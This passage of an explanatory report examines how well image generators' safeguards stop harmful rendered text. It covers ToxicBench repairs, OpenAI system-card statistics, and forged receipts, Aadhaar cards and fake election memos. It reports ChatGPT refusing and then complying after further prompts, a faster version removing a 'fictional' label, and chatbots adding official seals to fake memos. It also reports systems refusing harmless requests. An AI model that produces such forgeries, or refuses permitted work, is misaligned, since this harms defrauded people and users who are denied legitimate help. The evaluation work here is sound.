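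ESD seemed to have the best balance of the three methods, with an increase of 3.30 for offensive words and 2.10 for harmless ones. But it doesn't work with the way Stable Diffusion 3 removes noise, so Kumar and colleagues had to test it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. In their sample pictures, that model produced no coherent text even before they changed it. ESD had turned one meaningless string into another, so the difference in distance is weak evidence about safety. A developer should test a safeguard on a model that has the new capability, because a safeguard can look effective on an older model that couldn't produce the harmful output anyway.

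### Repairing the part that draws letters

In the first version of their study, Kumar and colleagues tried to repair the text encoder. They retrained it on the word pairs until its output for a prompt with an offensive word nearly matched the original encoder's output for the harmless version. On Stable Diffusion 3, the NGramLD distance rose by 2.05 for offensive words and only 0.75 for harmless ones.

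Another measure from the same experiment, how well the letters matched the requested word, was less encouraging. The score fell from 90 to 60 for harmless words and from 93 to 69 for offensive ones, so by this measure the repair hurt harmless text more. The published version drops this approach. Kumar and colleagues explain there that retraining the encoder doesn't suit every type of generator and consistently worked less well than their new method.

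The new method relies on a discovery by Staniszewski and colleagues about which layers of an image generator control text. They generated a picture from one prompt but gave a single layer information from another prompt. If the word in the picture changed and the background stayed the same, that layer controlled the text. In Stable Diffusion 3, only one of the 24 layers that receive information from the prompt controlled the text, and it contained 0.23 percent of the model's parameters. In SDXL, three of 70 did.

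Kumar and colleagues retrained only these layers. For each offensive prompt, they made two almost identical pictures, one with the offensive word and one with its harmless partner. They added noise to the offensive picture and had the model remove it, still using the offensive prompt. The training penalised any difference between the result and the harmless picture. The model learned to draw something harmless when a user requested an offensive word, even one it had not seen in training.

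The table shows how far the repair moved each kind of text from the requested word.

| Generator | Offensive words | Harmless words |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | +3.63 | +2.07 |
| DeepFloyd IF | +4.72 | +3.78 |
| SDXL | +5.69 | +4.75 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, the repair suppressed offensive words much more than AURA did and damaged harmless ones about as much. On SDXL, the repair increased the distance for offensive and harmless words by such similar amounts that the criticism of AURA applies here too. Limiting the repair to the text layers was still worthwhile, because retraining all the comparable layers in Stable Diffusion 3 raised the distance for offensive words by only 0.49.

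The user study gives a clearer idea of what these numbers mean for people.

| Pictures made from | Recognised before repair | Recognised after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive prompts | 79% | 27% |
| Misspelled offensive prompts | 76% | 11% |
| Harmless prompts | 83% | 55% |

The result for misspelled words is impressive because the training included none and OCR filters struggle with them. But about a quarter of the offensive pictures were still recognisable, and the repair made a third of the previously readable harmless text unreadable. Kumar and colleagues call this a moderate effect, but a company that sells an image generator for making posters and menus would probably consider the product broken.

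The repair also has a narrow scope. ToxicBench tests words and short phrases, and although the method also worked on prompts 2.4 times longer, those are still far shorter than a full page. A page can be hateful without containing a slur, and the training pairs do not prepare the model for that. FLUX, which spelled most accurately in the detection test, is missing from the main repair results. Kumar and colleagues did extend the new method to Infinity, an autoregressive generator that the encoder repair could not handle. Koltermann reported in *Memes Without Hate Speech* (April 2026) that the team had not released its repaired models and was working on newer diffusion models.

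A company that hosts its own generator has a less destructive option. Staniszewski and colleagues replaced the offensive word with a harmless one while the model was generating the picture, and only in the layers that control text. They tested this on 400 prompts and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of the text in the images. On Stable Diffusion 3, the score was 0.018, compared with 0.571 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers pictures away from unwanted content. Rewriting the whole prompt scored slightly better, at 0.015, but changed the rest of the picture more. The swap happens only when a check detects an offensive word in the prompt, so it leaves harmless requests alone but misses any offensive word the check misses.

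### Why downloaded copies stay unrepaired

Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off the external safety filters before generating their images, as any user of an open-weight model can. Repairing the model itself avoids that problem, but it protects only against people who use the repaired version. The developer can publish a new version and delete the old one from its website, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

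Other developers have also retrained many of those copies into different models. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested Juggernaut-XL, which was built from SDXL, and AbsoluteReality, which was built from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The distributors of both models advertise that the models can make sexual content. Even if the makers of SDXL released a perfect fix, Juggernaut-XL would not change unless its own developers rebuilt it from the fixed version.

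Most users would have a good reason to keep the old model if the repaired one were worse at writing harmless text. Someone who makes birthday cards gains nothing from a generator that refuses to draw slurs, and loses a lot if it can no longer spell the greeting. More people would therefore adopt a repair that has little effect on harmless text.

A determined user might also undo the repair. Staniszewski and colleagues retrained the three text layers of SDXL on about 74,000 captioned images and improved its spelling without harming its other abilities. Someone could try similar training on a repaired model, using pictures that contain offensive words. The repair takes little compute because it changes so few layers, and reversing it would probably take little compute for the same reason.

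The problem grows as better open models appear. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues used prompts for hate speech, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced hateful images 70 percent of the time and FLUX.1 dev 62 percent, compared with 28 to 36 percent for SDXL and the two community models. The instructions for writing these prompts suggested slurs drawn as text, among other things, so better spelling may explain part of the difference. The developer of an open-weight model has to find and close the gap before release. After that, the websites where people post the pictures have to do much of the filtering, with moderation tools like those that missed most of the hate speech in these tests.

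### Building a grid of safeguards and harms

A developer can extend the ToxicBench approach to every entry on its list of harms by making a grid with a row for each harm surface and a column for each safeguard. Seven harm surfaces and five safeguards would give 35 cells. For each cell, the developer needs to measure the share of harmful outputs that the safeguard catches and the share of legitimate outputs that it blocks or spoils.

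Kumar and colleagues' results fill part of one row, the one for offensive words. The table shows that row vertically to make it easier to read.

| Safeguard | Effect on offensive words | Cost to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify on the prompt | Catches 100%, but the team chose the words with Detoxify | Unknown |
| Multiheaded Detector | Catches 6–16% | Unknown |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Catches 27–46% | Unknown |
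| OCR plus Detoxify | Catches 50–91% | Unknown |
| Retrained text layers | Recognisable pictures fall from 79% to 27% | Readable harmless text falls from 83% to 55% |

The retrained model looks bad beside the filters partly because it is the only safeguard here with a measured cost. Published tests will not fill many of the other cells. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) notes that existing safety benchmarks still rarely evaluate the risks of text rendering. The developer will have to run most of the tests itself, and can use the same steps for each row:

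1. Write plain requests for the harmful output, and pair each with a similar request that the rules allow. A forged invoice could go with a blank invoice template, and a weapon diagram with a diagram for a chemistry class.
2. Generate the pictures with the new model while its safeguards are off, under the same security as any other dangerous test.
3. Have people label the pictures, and set aside those in which the harm failed to appear.
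4. Run each safeguard separately on both the harmful and the legitimate pictures.
5. Record both rates, the number of pictures, and the versions of the generator and the safeguard.

Safeguards that change the model need a slightly different test, because they don't accept or reject finished pictures. The developer can give the original and altered models the same prompts and ask people whether the harm is gone and whether the legitimate pictures are still usable. Spelling distances are useful for comparing many versions quickly, but the user study revealed a drawback that would have been hard to guess from a spelling distance that rose by two or three letters.

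Some cells will be close to zero, which a small test can confirm. For example, Detoxify is unlikely to flag a forged receipt, because the words on a receipt are polite. If 20 realistic fakes all pass, the developer can stop testing that filter on receipts and look for another safeguard. Promising cells need larger samples. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful pictures, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 83 to 94 percent.

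The test needs an even larger sample of legitimate pictures, since they make up nearly all of a real service's traffic. Suppose one picture in 1,000 contains an offensive word, and a filter catches 91 percent of those while wrongly blocking 2 percent of the rest. Out of a million pictures, it would block 910 offensive ones and 19,980 harmless ones. Only about 4 percent of the blocked pictures would be offensive, compared with about 98 percent in a test where half the pictures were offensive. The grid should therefore record the share of legitimate pictures blocked, which doesn't depend on how common the harmful ones are.

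The developer also has to retest the filters when the generator changes. Someone who had tested OCR filtering only on SDXL might have rejected it, though it worked much better on FLUX. OCR filtering could also become less effective, for instance if a new generator learns to produce decorative lettering that people can read but OCR can't.

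## Measuring the whole system before release

To find out how many harmful pictures will reach users, a developer has to attack the finished product and count what gets through, as well as test each filter separately. Separate tests aren't enough because a request passes through several safeguards, and the model may refuse or soften it before any filter acts. OpenAI published results from whole-product tests in its system cards of March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, and simple arithmetic shows how strong a conclusion they can support.

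### What 25 examples can show

In March 2025, OpenAI turned thousands of conversations from outside testers into an automated test of 4o image generation, and generated thousands more conversations from its written policies. One score, "not_unsafe", is the share of cases in which the system did not produce a forbidden image. The table shows that score with every safeguard switched on.

| Risk area | Outside testers: examples | Score | Automated: examples | Score |
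|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 1,266 | 0.952 | 1,627 | 0.968 |
| Erotic content | 364 | 0.979 | 927 | 0.992 |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 25 | 0.999 | 309 | 0.977 |

The best score, 0.999, comes from the smallest sample, which has 25 yes-or-no results. No fraction of 25 equals 0.999, because 24 out of 25 is 0.960 and 25 out of 25 is 1.000. The over-refusal score in the same row, 0.959, is also 0.001 below a possible value, 0.960. Perhaps the system passed all 25 and the software truncated the scores instead of rounding them.

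If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing 25 independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 11 percent. A perfect result on 25 examples therefore shows only, at 95 percent confidence, that the true failure rate is at most about 11 percent. It doesn't show that the system handled illicit instructions better than violent, abusive or hateful imagery, where it failed 4.8 percent of the time. A system with that failure rate would pass 25 trials in a row 29 percent of the time.

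| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual formula for error bars fails on small samples. When every trial passes, it gives an error bar of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval and advise treating each sub-task separately. The thousands of conversations about other subjects do not reduce the uncertainty in the result from the 25 on illicit instructions.

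The 309 automated examples are more useful. A score of 0.977 means about seven failures, which is consistent with a true failure rate between 1.1 and 4.6 percent on that kind of test.

The human sample may include fewer than 25 forbidden requests. The score of 0.959 suggests that OpenAI divided by all 25 examples when it measured both over-refusal and unsafe output. If some of those requests were allowed, they could not test whether the system blocks forbidden ones. If only 15 were forbidden, the highest plausible failure rate would be 18 percent.

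### Two checks with overlapping blind spots

For Images 2.0, OpenAI reported how its safeguards worked together. It generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke those rules. For each of those 685, OpenAI then recorded whether the prompt check and the image check would have caught it.

| | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
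|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Together the checks caught 658 images, or 96.1 percent. The image check alone missed 12.7 percent and the prompt check alone missed 22.8 percent. If those misses were independent, both checks would have missed 12.7 percent of 22.8 percent, or about 20 images, but they both missed 27. The prompt check was weaker where OpenAI most needed it, catching only 69 percent of the images that the image check missed, compared with 78 percent of those the image check caught.

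Seven extra images is a small discrepancy, and independent checks would produce one this large about one time in 20. But a coverage gap would produce the same pattern. Suppose ten of the 685 images belonged to a category neither check covered. Both checks would miss those ten, and independent misses among the other 675 would add about 17, for a total of 27. Borderline images that are hard for any checker to judge could have the same effect. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by sorting the 27 images by type of harm, but the card doesn't include that breakdown.

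A developer who multiplies the miss rates of separate filters can badly underestimate how many harmful images get past all of them. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful images will together let through 1 percent if their misses are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same images.

Thinking mode shows little sign of this overlap. The grader found 464 violating images, of which the two checks together caught 406 and missed 58. The image check missed 107 of the 464 and the prompt check missed 242, so if their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 56.

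The checks were weaker in thinking mode, though, missing one violating image in eight, compared with one in 25 in standard mode. OpenAI's "safe output" figure is still almost the same for both, at 99.2 percent in thinking mode and 99.1 percent in standard mode, because it also counts images that never broke the rules. Only 6.7 percent of images broke the rules in thinking mode, compared with 22.0 percent in standard mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

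That training gives real protection, but it may not extend to a new kind of harm. If thinking mode drew forged invoices as readily as birthday cards, users would depend on the weaker pair of checks.

The thinking-mode sample also contains less information than its size suggests. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts repeatedly to collect enough violating images, for a total of 6,944. Images from the same prompt are likely to be similar, and Bowyer and colleagues show that treating related results as independent makes error bars too narrow.

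### Who decides what counts as harmful

All of these figures depend on the grader. OpenAI had it judge each image ten times and used the consensus. Repetition reduces random mistakes but not those the grader makes every time. If it always labels a forged invoice harmless, the invoice is not counted among the 685 violating images, so measured recall doesn't fall when both filters miss it.

The grader and the filters may well make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Using a grader from another company may not be enough, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot. Neither study tested image filters, but the findings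 may still apply because OpenAI's grader and image monitor both use AI reasoning to apply the company's policies.

People can find such mistakes by checking a sample of the grader's decisions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends estimating the grader's bias from a small set of human labels and correcting the final result for it. Reporting that the grader usually agrees with people is not enough, because the remaining errors can lead to a false finding.

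The sample should include images that the grader passed. The standard-mode test had 2,427 of these. If people checked 200 of them and found that four broke the rules, that would imply about 49 violations among all the passed images. If the filters had missed those too, the number of undetected images would rise from 27 to 76, and recall would fall from 96.1 to about 90 percent.

Zhu and colleagues checked the AI judges in *FVH-Bench* by having three people rate each of 300 images, and found that the human and AI scores agreed closely. OpenAI reports no comparable check in its cards, although it acknowledges in the September card that automated labels may contain errors.

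### What an overall rate hides

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, on the same prompts as Images 2.0. Sunburst, the main model, showed the user an unsafe image for 1.09 percent of the prompts. The rate was 1.41 percent for Flare and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0.

Averages like these can hide a complete failure in a small category. If forged records made up 1 percent of the prompts and every forgery got through, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. OpenAI also published results for nine policy areas, which make such failures easier to spot. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image, as OpenAI's label implies.

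| Policy area (Sunburst) | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown | Share of unsafe images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
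| Other | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| All prompts | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Wrongdoing has the highest rate of unsafe images shown, and the safeguards missed more than a fifth of the unsafe images in this area. It is also the only area where both new models did worse than Images 2.0, with 2.86 percent for Sunburst and 3.27 percent for Flare, against 2.45 percent for the older model.

The card does not give the sample sizes, but those three wrongdoing rates are evenly spaced, about 0.41 points apart, which would fit seven, eight and six failures out of 245 prompts. If so, Sunburst did worse than Images 2.0 by one image. OpenAI is right that this difference is not statistically significant.

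But a test on so few failures could hardly have detected a moderate decline. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only prompts where the two models had different outcomes. Even if Sunburst had failed on every prompt where Images 2.0 failed, the difference would have been significant only with six additional failures, so its failures could have almost doubled, from six to 11, without a significant result.

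Sunburst's lower overall rate of unsafe images shown was also not a statistically significant improvement. The perfect score on extremism seems to come from only 39 prompts, so the true failure rate could still be about 7 percent. The low share of wrongdoing images blocked is harder to attribute to chance. By the inferred counts, the safeguards blocked 25 of 32 unsafe images in this category. The true share is plausibly between 61 and 89 percent, which is still below the overall 95 percent.

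OpenAI's table has no separate row for forgery. Some cases may fall under wrongdoing, and a false election notice might count as political. OpenAI's footnote says "Other" includes fabricated depictions of real people, but a forged invoice may not depict anyone. The table therefore doesn't show how many forged documents, if any, the test contained.

*FVH-Bench*, which does include forgery, gives very different results from OpenAI's tests. GPT Image 2, the version of Images 2.0 offered to developers, refused only 5.38 percent of the 669 harmful requests, and the AI judges found that nearly all the pictures it produced clearly achieved the requested harm. The difference shows how much a safety score depends on which harms the testers include. It doesn't disprove OpenAI's 99.1 percent, because Zhu and colleagues used their own definition of harm and may have reached the model through a service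 with fewer safeguards than ChatGPT.

### What refusals cost

In March 2025, OpenAI measured both safety and how often the system refused acceptable requests, because a system that refuses every request would have a perfect safety score. It ran its tests first with only the prompt and output filters, then again with the chat model also allowed to refuse requests.

| Test | Unsafe: filters only | Unsafe: with chat refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | Over-refusal: with chat refusals |
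|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' conversations, chat refusals lowered the "not_overrefuse" score from 0.941 to 0.856. For every 1,000 conversations, these refusals prevented 16 unsafe results and added 85 wrongful refusals, or about five for each unsafe result prevented. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent.

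In the real-world scenarios, chat refusals prevented about three unsafe results per 1,000 and added about three wrongful refusals. This is a much better trade-off, although the ratio is rough because the changes are so small. The same test had the highest unsafe rate, 6.8 percent even with every safeguard on. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the result is a reason to test ordinary requests as well as adversarial ones.

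OpenAI chose to be more permissive in borderline cases than it had been with DALL·E. It argued that some lines, such as the one between bullying and self-mocking humour, are hard to draw in advance, and that real use would help it find the right balance. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT sometimes blocked pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli, even though OpenAI's rules allowed them.

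Another argument for allowing readable text is that many honest users need it. Small businesses need invoice templates, film-makers need prop documents, and banks need sample forgeries to train their staff. A filter that blocks all of these burdens those users, while a determined forger can switch to an open-weight model.

One argument for blocking is that misuse harms people who never agreed to the risk. An employer who pays a fake expense claim, for example, gets nothing from the image generator. When a developer learns from real use, some of the losses fall on people like this employer. A user whose invoice template is refused, by contrast, can usually make one in a word processor. Forgers also have other tools, but many casual cheats would not bother to install one.

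The better choice depends on how severe the harm is. If blocking causes five wrongful refusals for each unsafe image it prevents, it is worthwhile only if the image does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A usable weapons diagram easily passes that test, but a tasteless joke probably doesn't. A developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each harm and publish both scores for each.

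The trade-off also depends on the quality of the safeguards. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four image generators, one of them through two services, on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). For example, DALL·E 3 refused to illustrate a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft.

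A better filter can catch more harm without blocking more harmless images. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a general AI model, a broad safety policy and asked it to judge 500 harmful images, of which it caught 62.6 percent. The same model caught 90.8 percent when they broke the judgement into specific questions about the image's content, its potential for harm and how the visual form supported that harm. Neither method flagged any of 200 harmless images, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, a filter would wrongly block 45 million of the 3 billion images that people make with OpenAI's tools each week.

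Rewriting a request can also avoid a refusal, but Cheng and colleagues found that it often changed what the user had asked for. Thinking mode in Images 2.0 also turns some requests into safer ones, and OpenAI didn't report how often this spoiled a legitimate request. Neither the April nor the September 2026 card includes an over-refusal score, so readers can't tell how much of the safety came from refusing legitimate requests.

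### A checklist for reading a system card

1. **Which product did the developer test?** Safeguards can differ between a website and a developer service. Cheng and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 refused 88 percent of harmless prompts about individual privacy through ChatGPT, but only 7.5 percent through the developer interface.
2. **How many examples are in each row?** If a row has no failures, divide three by the number of examples for a quick estimate of the highest plausible failure rate. Treat a row without a sample size as weak evidence.
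3. **What is the percentage a share of?** A share of all prompts includes requests that the model handled safely by itself. To judge the filters, look for the share of harmful images they caught.
4. **Did the developer test the safeguards together?** If the card gives only separate catch rates, do not multiply the miss rates. Ask for the number of harmful images that every safeguard missed.
5. **Who labelled the images?** If an AI model did, look for a human check that includes images the model considered safe.
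6. **Does each serious harm have its own result?** Compare the rows with an independent list of harms. If forged documents have no row, the card provides no evidence about how well the system stops them.
7. **What did the safeguards cost honest users?** The over-refusal score should come from the same version and settings as the safety score, and the harmless requests should closely resemble the harmful ones.
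8. **Did the test include editing over several turns?** A user can start with a harmless document and change it one line at a time. Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole sequences of edits because a filter may respond differently as the requests accumulate.
9. **Do comparisons between versions use the same test?** Images 2.0 let through unsafe images for 0.87 percent of attempts in the April card's standard-mode test, but for 1.64 percent of prompts in September's. Comparing April's 0.87 percent with Sunburst's 1.09 percent would make the newer model look worse, although it had the lower rate when OpenAI tested both on the same prompts.

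## Forged documents after release

Four days after OpenAI added 4o image generation to ChatGPT, Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, posted a picture of a fake receipt for a lavish meal at a real San Francisco steakhouse. Das wrote that too many everyday checks accept pictures as proof, and that the era of relying on them was over. Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025) reported the post. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms linked to AI, lists fake prescriptions alongside the receipts.

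### What people made in the first weeks

A week after the launch, a reporter tested the generator for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025). The first attempt at a coffee-shop receipt had no logo and a false address, but later versions were more believable. ChatGPT also made a fake document stating that Apple had hired a software engineer, with a name and salary. Other users had already shared forged cease-and-desist letters, which demand that someone stop doing something or face legal action.

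TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* found that the forged receipts looked a little too clean and sometimes had the wrong total. A busy manager may not check the total, though expense software easily can.

ChatGPT was less consistent with identity papers. *Regional Bias in AI Safety*, from the Indian newsletter Deepfake Watch, compared several documents and found that ChatGPT readily made Aadhaar cards, India's most widely used proof of identity, for people who did not exist. Outlook Money's *ChatGPT can generate fake Aadhaar, PAN cards* reports that ChatGPT refused at first, then produced a mock-up after a few more prompts.

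| Document requested | What ChatGPT did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-shop receipt | Made it | Axios |
| Proof of a job at Apple | Made it | Axios |
| New Jersey driver's licence | Refused, but offered a generic card that looked unconvincing | Axios |
| US Green Card | Refused one tester, and gave another a card marked "Fictional Use Only" | Deepfake Watch |
| Indian passport or PAN tax card | Refused | Deepfake Watch |
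| Aadhaar card | Made it, in one case after first refusing | Deepfake Watch, Outlook Money |

*Fake Aadhaar cards spark concern* (Business Today, 2025) reports that by April 4, forged Aadhaar cards were appearing on social media and users had made more than 700 million images of all kinds with the new tool. If one in 10,000 of those images was a forged document, that would be 70,000 forgeries in less than two weeks.

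The fake Aadhaar cards lacked valid QR codes, so an official verification check would expose them, but a person who only glanced at a card might not notice the forgery. The researchers and security companies that Axios contacted had not yet seen a clear case of fraudsters using images from the new tool.

### What OpenAI had decided

OpenAI's usage policies already banned fraud, so reporters asked why ChatGPT would draw a fake receipt. According to Firstpost's *ChatGPT 4o can generate realistic fake receipts*, spokesperson Taya Christianson replied that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" and suggested that fake receipts could help teach people about money. OpenAI also said it monitored the images people made, acted against users who broke its policies, and attached metadata identifying every image as AI-generated.

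Fake receipts look more like an accepted risk than a coverage gap, because OpenAI defended the ability to generate them and did not promise to remove it. But it offered this defense only after the first complaints, and there is no public evidence that it had considered receipts before the launch.

OpenAI also published no evidence that its two remaining safeguards, monitoring and metadata, worked on receipts. Monitoring gives OpenAI little evidence of fraud, because a receipt for a classroom exercise can look the same as one for a false expense claim, and the fraud happens later, outside ChatGPT. The metadata helps only if it stays in the file and the employer checks for it.

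The Aadhaar cards are harder to explain as a deliberate choice. ChatGPT's response to Deepfake Watch's tester was that a sample Indian passport could be "mistaken for a real government-issued document". The same is true of an Aadhaar card, which people use for banking and social benefits. Either OpenAI's rule covered all government identity papers and the filter missed these cards, or the rule named particular documents and left out Aadhaar. OpenAI could have found either problem before launch by asking ChatGPT, in plain words, for the main identity card of each large country.

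OpenAI's replies about receipts did not address letters and employment documents, so they don't show whether the company had made a decision about those.

### How much money people lost

The most widely quoted figures on fake receipts come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims and therefore benefits when employers worry about fraud. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), from a British accountancy body, and PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) report these shares:

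| Date | AI-generated share of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0% |
| September 2025 | About 14% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 70.8% |

The amounts of money are much less dramatic. The last figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed a total of $148,143. The average was about $100 per receipt, $200 per employee and $850 per company.

The PYMNTS headline also overstates the data. AppZen counted fake documents, but employees can commit expense fraud with a genuine receipt, for instance by claiming a personal purchase as a business expense. In a survey for Emburse, which also sells expense software, more than a quarter of US employees admitted doing this because of their financial situation. AI-generated receipts could therefore make up 71 percent of the fake documents but a much smaller share of all expense fraud.

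A rising AI share of fake documents does not show that forgery increased. Suppose a group of companies caught 100 fakes in 2024, none made with AI. If they caught 100 again in 2026 and 71 came from image generators, people would have changed tools while the amount of forgery stayed the same. If they instead caught 100 fakes made without AI and 245 made with it, the AI share would also be 71 percent, but forgery would have more than tripled. Readers could tell these cases apart if AppZen published the number of fakes per 1,000 claims for each year.

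The count also depends on what the software can detect. Schneier (2025), in *Faking Receipts with AI*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that such software looks for metadata from an AI tool, then for clues such as server names that repeat across receipts. A fake with neither would not be counted. AppZen's zero for March 2025 may partly reflect how well its software could recognise AI images at the time.

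The timing still fits the new image generator, since AppZen's figures rose only after its release in late March 2025. ICAEW, citing the *Financial Times*, linked the increase to the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, but that launch did not include the image generator.

News reports often pair AppZen's figures with one from Ramp, another finance-software company, which flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. Ramp's figure is weaker evidence, because the reports don't say how many of those invoices came from an image generator.

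The Emburse survey suggests a much larger problem. Four in ten US employees said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt: 19 percent for a purchase that never happened, 15 percent to inflate a real expense, and 6 percent to replace a lost receipt. The last group made a false document but may have claimed only what their employer owed them.

These answers are hard to reconcile with AppZen's count. Even if the 174 companies had only 1,000 employees each, the 745 people caught would be less than half a percent of their combined workforce. The software probably misses many fakes, but it would have to miss nearly all of them for the count to match the survey. The people surveyed may differ from the employees of AppZen's customers, or may have interpreted the question loosely.

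The survey also doesn't show that AI made people less honest. The University of Technology Sydney's article *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) cites a 2024 survey, taken before ChatGPT could draw a convincing receipt, in which 24 percent of employees admitted expense fraud and another 15 percent were considering it. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 24 and 40 percent isn't evidence of an increase.

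The evidence on refunds, insurance claims and identity checks is weaker still. In 2025, Firstpost only warned that online marketplaces, gig-work platforms and travel reimbursement systems might be targeted. To measure losses, investigators would need to record how the forger made each document, and they often can't tell this from the document. Overall, the evidence supports the conclusion that many employees have used AI to make fake receipts, but the sums caught so far are small and nobody has shown how much total fraud has grown.

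### Photo editors could already do this

A common objection is that image generators added nothing new, because people could already forge documents with photo editors. Schneier's short history of fake receipts supports this. Decades ago, forging a receipt required special paper and a printer, and one British company advertised fake receipts to people hiding affairs. Once receipts were computerised, a forger needed only some artistic skill. Image generators remove most of the need for that skill.

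ICAEW says that doctoring receipts is an old fraud that has become easier to commit. The law firm Hogan Lovells also considers fabricated expense receipts an old type of fraud, but writes that the tools have become more accessible, faster and more credible.

The objection is correct about the kind of harm. An employer who reimburses a fake meal receipt loses the same amount whether it was made with a printer, a photo editor or ChatGPT. Every fraud described in the evidence on expense claims was already possible in 2024.

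Making forgery easier can change who commits fraud and how often. Few people will spend an hour of skilled work faking a receipt for a $15 lunch, but more might if it took a minute. The result would probably be more forgers, less skilled forgers and smaller fraudulent claims.

The best evidence that cheaper forgery makes small frauds worthwhile is the size of the claims. In AppZen's data, AI-generated receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates. PYMNTS offers another explanation, that employees keep the amounts low to stay under the limit for automatic approval. Forgers had that reason before AI, so it explains the difference only if users of AI tools are more careful about the limits. Both explanations could be partly right.

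It is less certain whether there are now more forgers, because neither AppZen's percentages nor the Emburse survey has a comparable figure from before the launch. A stronger test would be to follow the same companies from 2024 to 2026 and count how many employees submitted a fake document for the first time. If that number stayed level while the share of fakes made with AI rose, it would mean that existing forgers had switched to AI.

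Traditional receipt checks look for signs of editing, such as mismatched fonts or blurred pixels around an altered figure. A generated receipt may have none of these signs, because nobody altered a real one. Receipt fraud is an old problem, but these checks were designed to catch edited receipts, so an employer that relies on them may have a coverage gap of its own.

### Official letters and the 2026 election

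Forged receipts can support small frauds, but a single convincing fake of an official election letter could mislead many people. In August 2024, text still helped to expose election fakes. Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) reported that pictures from the generator on X had telltale signs such as garbled text.

Two years later, that sign had mostly disappeared. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 for its study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that text might have been a giveaway a couple of years earlier but was now "super convincing".

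*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a test in which researchers first presented six chatbots with false text claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six disputed the claims, even when pressed. But when the researchers asked for false pictures, audio and video, every tool tested produced convincing fakes, including a memo on "official" federal letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters.

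The companies had evidently prepared their chatbots to reject false claims in conversation, but the chatbots did not reliably refuse to generate pictures of documents making the same claims. Some tools also made the fakes more convincing by adding government seals or real officials that nobody had requested, which a photo editor does not do.

In the researchers' test, a reply from Grok, the chatbot on X, included a statement that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. This was unusually direct evidence of a missing rule. Chatbots' descriptions of their own rules are not always reliable, but Norden said the instructions published for Grok appeared to support this one. In a later run, Grok still helped, but its reply no longer included the statement.

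ChatGPT applied its rule unevenly. The slower version, which reasons before it answers, would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the label, but the faster version removed it. A developer that tested only the slower version would have missed this.

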